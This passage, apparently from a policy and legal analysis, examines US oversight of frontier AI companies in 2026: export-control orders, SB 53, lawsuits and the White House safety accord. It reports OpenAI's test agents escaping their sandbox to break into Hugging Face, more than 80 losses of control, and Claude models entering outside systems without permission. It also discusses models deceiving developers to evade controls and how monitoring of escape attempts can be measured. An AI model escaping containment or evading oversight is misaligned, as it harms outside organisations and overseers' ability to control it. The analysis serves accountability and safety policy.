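The June order was a severe control, but it gave the public almost no evidence about whether Fable was dangerous. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that private orders to single companies leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

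Some secrecy was justified, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the government could have said how serious the problem was and what would fix it without giving instructions. Instead, much of the public account came from Anthropic, including the statement that government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A company's report of a favourable official opinion is weaker evidence than one from the officials themselves.

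After the order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. These promises should improve scrutiny by government experts, but they don't require anyone to publish what the experts find.

In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its approach. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, lists their main questions:

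- What standards make a model a national-security risk?
- What legal authority supports the export-control orders?
- Which agencies decide?
- What recourse does a company have?

The senators also appealed to the national interest, warning that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune that price was the bigger reason customers were switching, though he agreed that unpredictability made things worse. The senators' questions are good whether or not their warning is right.

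The day before the letter was reported, the administration said it had finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but did not release it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are subject to the framework, had reportedly seen a draft and proposed edits, so they knew more about it than the public did.

The California lawsuit produced much more public evidence than either government action. It showed, for example, that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical way to enforce its limits on military use. The two restrictions Anthropic fought to keep were only contract terms, which it would have had to rely on the Pentagon to follow. This information helps people judge Anthropic's claims, and neither side had an obvious reason to publicize it.

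### Military work and secrecy

Other AI companies had already loosened their limits on military work. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon drone project, Google had pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025 and explained the change partly by appealing to the national interest, saying that democracies should lead in AI.

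A developer may have good reasons to drop a ban. Armed forces have legitimate uses for AI, and a developer that works with them may be able to make those uses safer. Defence customers also check some things more thoroughly than most businesses do. Anthropic went through long vetting for its clearance, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it.

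But the public doesn't see those tests, and the developer can no longer see how defence customers use its product. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Its safeguards for commercial customers can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Closer defence ties can increase oversight within the government while leaving the public and the company knowing less.

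The Pentagon is also removing the limits companies set for themselves. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit, so it matters whether the law covers what AI makes possible and whether anyone can check that the military obeys it.

OpenAI amended its own Pentagon agreement in March and said the amended agreement prohibited domestic surveillance. According to the Center for AI Safety, sceptics replied that the wording was vague enough to allow it. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon breaking with Anthropic. To settle whether the agreement prevents domestic surveillance, outsiders would need the full contract and some record of how the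 Pentagon uses the models. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. Those reports could supply part of that record if they reach someone outside the Pentagon.

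## Choosing a response when a claim fails

People who find that a company's claim does not hold up can sue the company, report it to a regulator, change the law or attach conditions to something the company wants. The best response depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who can act | What they have to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement to the public | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | The statement was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them | Vague claims are hard to challenge |
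| Misleading statement to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shareholders | The statement was false and important; shareholders usually also have to prove intent and a loss | Courts excuse general praise and many forecasts |
| Breach of a published safety framework | California's attorney general | The company did not do what its framework says | The company writes the framework, and the penalties are small |
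| Unsafe conduct | State attorneys general, people harmed | The conduct harmed or endangered others | Cases are slow and usually start after the harm |
| A claim that nobody can check | Legislators, government buyers, investors | Nothing, if they can set conditions | They need something the company wants |
| An exemption based on a weak national-interest appeal | Legislators | Nothing, but they need evidence about the threat | Much of that evidence may be secret |

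### Misleading statements

The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, so even an unlikely disaster can be material. Shareholders who sue for fraud usually also have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood cost them money.

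Companies often defend a statement as puffery (praise too vague for anyone to rely on) or as a forecast. American law protects many forecasts if the company adds meaningful warnings. Similar-sounding safety claims can therefore carry very different legal risks.

| Statement | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "We prioritise safety" | Puffery, because no single fact would disprove it |
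| "We plan to monitor every training run by June" | A forecast, hard to challenge unless the company had no such plan |
| "Since 1 March we have monitored every training run" | A statement of fact, which one unmonitored run would disprove |

The nearest precedents are cases about AI washing, which means overstating what AI products can do. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the FTC began more than a dozen such cases in 2025. Many involved claims made to other businesses, so an AI developer cannot assume that the rules protect only consumers. Since 2024, the SEC has brought cases against investment advisers who misrepresented their use of AI.

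Private suits are harder to win. A federal court in California dismissed a shareholder case against a software company, according to another briefing on Mondaq. The court considered "we feel good about our ability to compete" too vague to mislead anyone. The company's claim that it already had 14 AI features available was specific enough to check, but the shareholders did not identify any that fell short. They also failed to show that executives knew the statements were false.

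These cases concern what products can do, so they apply to safety claims only by analogy. A coal mining case is a closer comparison. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued Massey Energy over its statements about safety, including published injury rates that they said were false. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to stay vague, since a dated, measurable promise carries more legal risk than a slogan. Regulators can reduce this incentive by requiring every company to make specific statements.

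Anthropic's stock market listing gave investors a stronger legal remedy. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving that anyone lied, and the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. But Anthropic's prospectus disclosed many risks, which makes it harder for buyers to argue that they weren't warned.

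State officials who oversee public pension funds have the most influence before an offering, when the company wants their money. They can ask it to state in the prospectus when it last tested each safeguard, who checked the result, and what they found.

### SB 53 and its first disputed case

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) avoids part of the problem with puffery by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

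Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in this group, that is about 0.2% of its annual revenue of just over $500 million. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk but sets no penalty for them.

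The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, which the Midas Project said triggered extra protections against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

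OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the protections were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

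OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI may have complied if the explanation only clarified the framework, but if it narrowed the framework, OpenAI arguably had to publish it as a change and give its reasons. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it has not announced a penalty. The dispute shows how much a company can gain from loose wording even when its framework is legally binding.

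### Incidents that companies may not have to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not have counted as one. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

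KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes a little too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it had not designed the test to make them attack a real company. They think it is harder to determine whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

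The definition requires officials to know a lot about an incident before they can demand a report on it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws should instead cover unexpected events, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures, including those involving models that a company uses only internally. They would also let agencies update the list and investigate. Laws can reasonably require reports on many more events if each report is short and quick to write than if each takes weeks.

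Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought the new request might also hinder competitors. That is possible, but the amendment would address a real gap, and legislators can limit the harm to competition by applying the requirement only to large developers.

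### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and its title page does not cite SB 53.

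The two claims require different evidence. To show deception, the state has to identify what OpenAI said and show that it was likely to mislead people. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, but learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state can show a public nuisance without proving that OpenAI said anything false. It argues that unsafe testing threatened businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value.

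OpenAI can reply that measuring a model's hacking ability is itself safety work, and that testing with the safeguards switched on would give a false reading. This is a good defence of running such tests, but a weaker defence of how OpenAI contained and monitored them. California courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly. In 2017, for example, an appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous.

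According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents (80 × $2,500 × 2), or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

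Attorney General Rob Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

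OpenAI is right that it was not alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. This does not excuse OpenAI if the allegations are true, but it shows a problem for regulators, because if only companies that disclose incidents get sued, the others learn to keep quiet. Mandatory reporting would reduce this incentive by making silence illegal.

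No court has yet ruled on California's allegations. Attorneys general from other states had already told OpenAI on August 4 that it might have broken consumer-protection and other laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Parts of their letter rely on press reports, so those parts are not independent evidence. Florida had sued in June over ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

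### The suit by four nonprofit groups

Also in November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* identifies the groups as the Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. The groups allege that the companies knowingly build systems they cannot reliably control, and want to block the companies from developing their AI models.

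The groups use the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that AI development had a 25% chance of leading to disaster. A warning like this can help show that a company knew of a danger, but it does not prove that a particular model was defective or that the company took too little care with it.

Private groups, unlike an attorney general, generally have to show that the conduct injured them in particular. Courts may also hesitate to stop an entire field of research when legislators have chosen not to. And if judges treat every public warning as an admission of guilt, executives will probably issue fewer warnings. A narrower suit over one unsafe practice would be easier to win and less likely to discourage companies from talking about risk.

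### The White House accord

Lawsuits do little about a claim that nobody outside the company can check. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, was partly an attempt to deal with such claims. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
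- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The administration and the companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
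|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted. By New Year's Day, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to measure the companies against at first.

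The accord is entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or detailed audit standard. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies choose their own auditors, as they already do with evaluators such as METR. Each company's reports go to its own board, and none of the four layers requires it to publish them.

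A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it or a state attorney general could do the same if a company announced an audit that never took place. Companies could also copy the accord's commitments into the frameworks they publish under SB 53, which would let California penalise a company that did not comply. A company's willingness to copy them would therefore be a good test of how seriously it takes the accord.

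California is working on stronger checks. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes two new state laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors. Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and asked experts to recommend further changes within two months. They are considering auditors based inside the laboratories, an emergency shut-off for frontier models and a wider definition of critical safety incidents.

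### Rewriting a safety promise

Legislators, government buyers and large customers can ask for better wording before they give a company what it wants. The accord's first layer includes a promise that each company will, in the wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nobody can guarantee that, and the promise does not say what happens if a model does it anyway. A contract or safety framework could say this instead:

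> From March 1, 2027, the company will monitor every training run and test in which a frontier model can run commands. It will detect and stop at least 95% of simulated escape attempts within ten minutes. An outside evaluator will stage 200 attempts each quarter without warning and publish the result within 30 days. If the company stops fewer than 190, it will suspend all tests of hacking ability until it passes a repeat test. It will give 90 days' public notice before weakening this clause.

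The clause sets a date, a verifier and a consequence, and its measure is the share of escape attempts that the company stops. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose the pass mark is 95%, but the company's monitoring really stops only 90% of escapes. It would still pass by luck about 39% of the time with 20 attempts, but only about 1% of the time with 200.

The clause has weaknesses. A company could tune its monitoring to the evaluator's simulations, so the evaluator has to keep changing them. A real model may also escape in a way that nobody simulated. And the company would have to suspend the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous, so the contract should forbid it to release a new model until those tests resume. Even so, an outsider could tell whether the company had kept this promise, which is impossible with the original.

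If the clause is in a contract, the other party could sue over a breach. If it is in an SB 53 framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty. If it is on a company's website, it is still a factual promise, which regulators could challenge more easily than a statement like "we prioritise safety".

### Rewriting a national-interest exemption

Legislators can treat a national-interest appeal in a similar way. Suppose that Congress requires a 30-day safety test before the release of a frontier model, and a company asks it to exempt "models important to America's lead over China". Any frontier model could fit that description, and the exemption would never end. A narrower version could read:

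> The Secretary of Commerce may let a developer release one named model before its 30-day test is complete. The Secretary must first find in writing that, on a published cybersecurity index, the best Chinese model has trailed the best American model by an average of less than 45 days over six months, and that the United States would probably lose its lead by waiting. The exemption expires after 90 days, and only Congress may renew it. The developer must still finish the test, report incidents and protect the model's weights. Within 60 days of expiry, the department's inspector general must report to Congress on whether the threat was real and whether the exemption helped.

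The six-month average stops a company from applying on the day a new Chinese model comes out, when the measured gap is smallest. No developer would qualify now if the gap is close to Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months. A company that objects that the threat is urgent anyway can propose a different measure and explain why it is better.

Some evidence about foreign AI programmes has to stay secret. The Secretary could publish a redacted finding and give the full version to the relevant congressional committees. Under a similar and sensible rule in SB 53, a developer can redact a published document to protect national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

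SB 53's exception for federal contracts also needs tighter wording. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and this exception has no expiry date or review. Outsiders may be unable to see the contract and check whether the conflict is real. California could require a developer that relies on the exception to notify the attorney general every year, identifying the contract and the conflicting duty.
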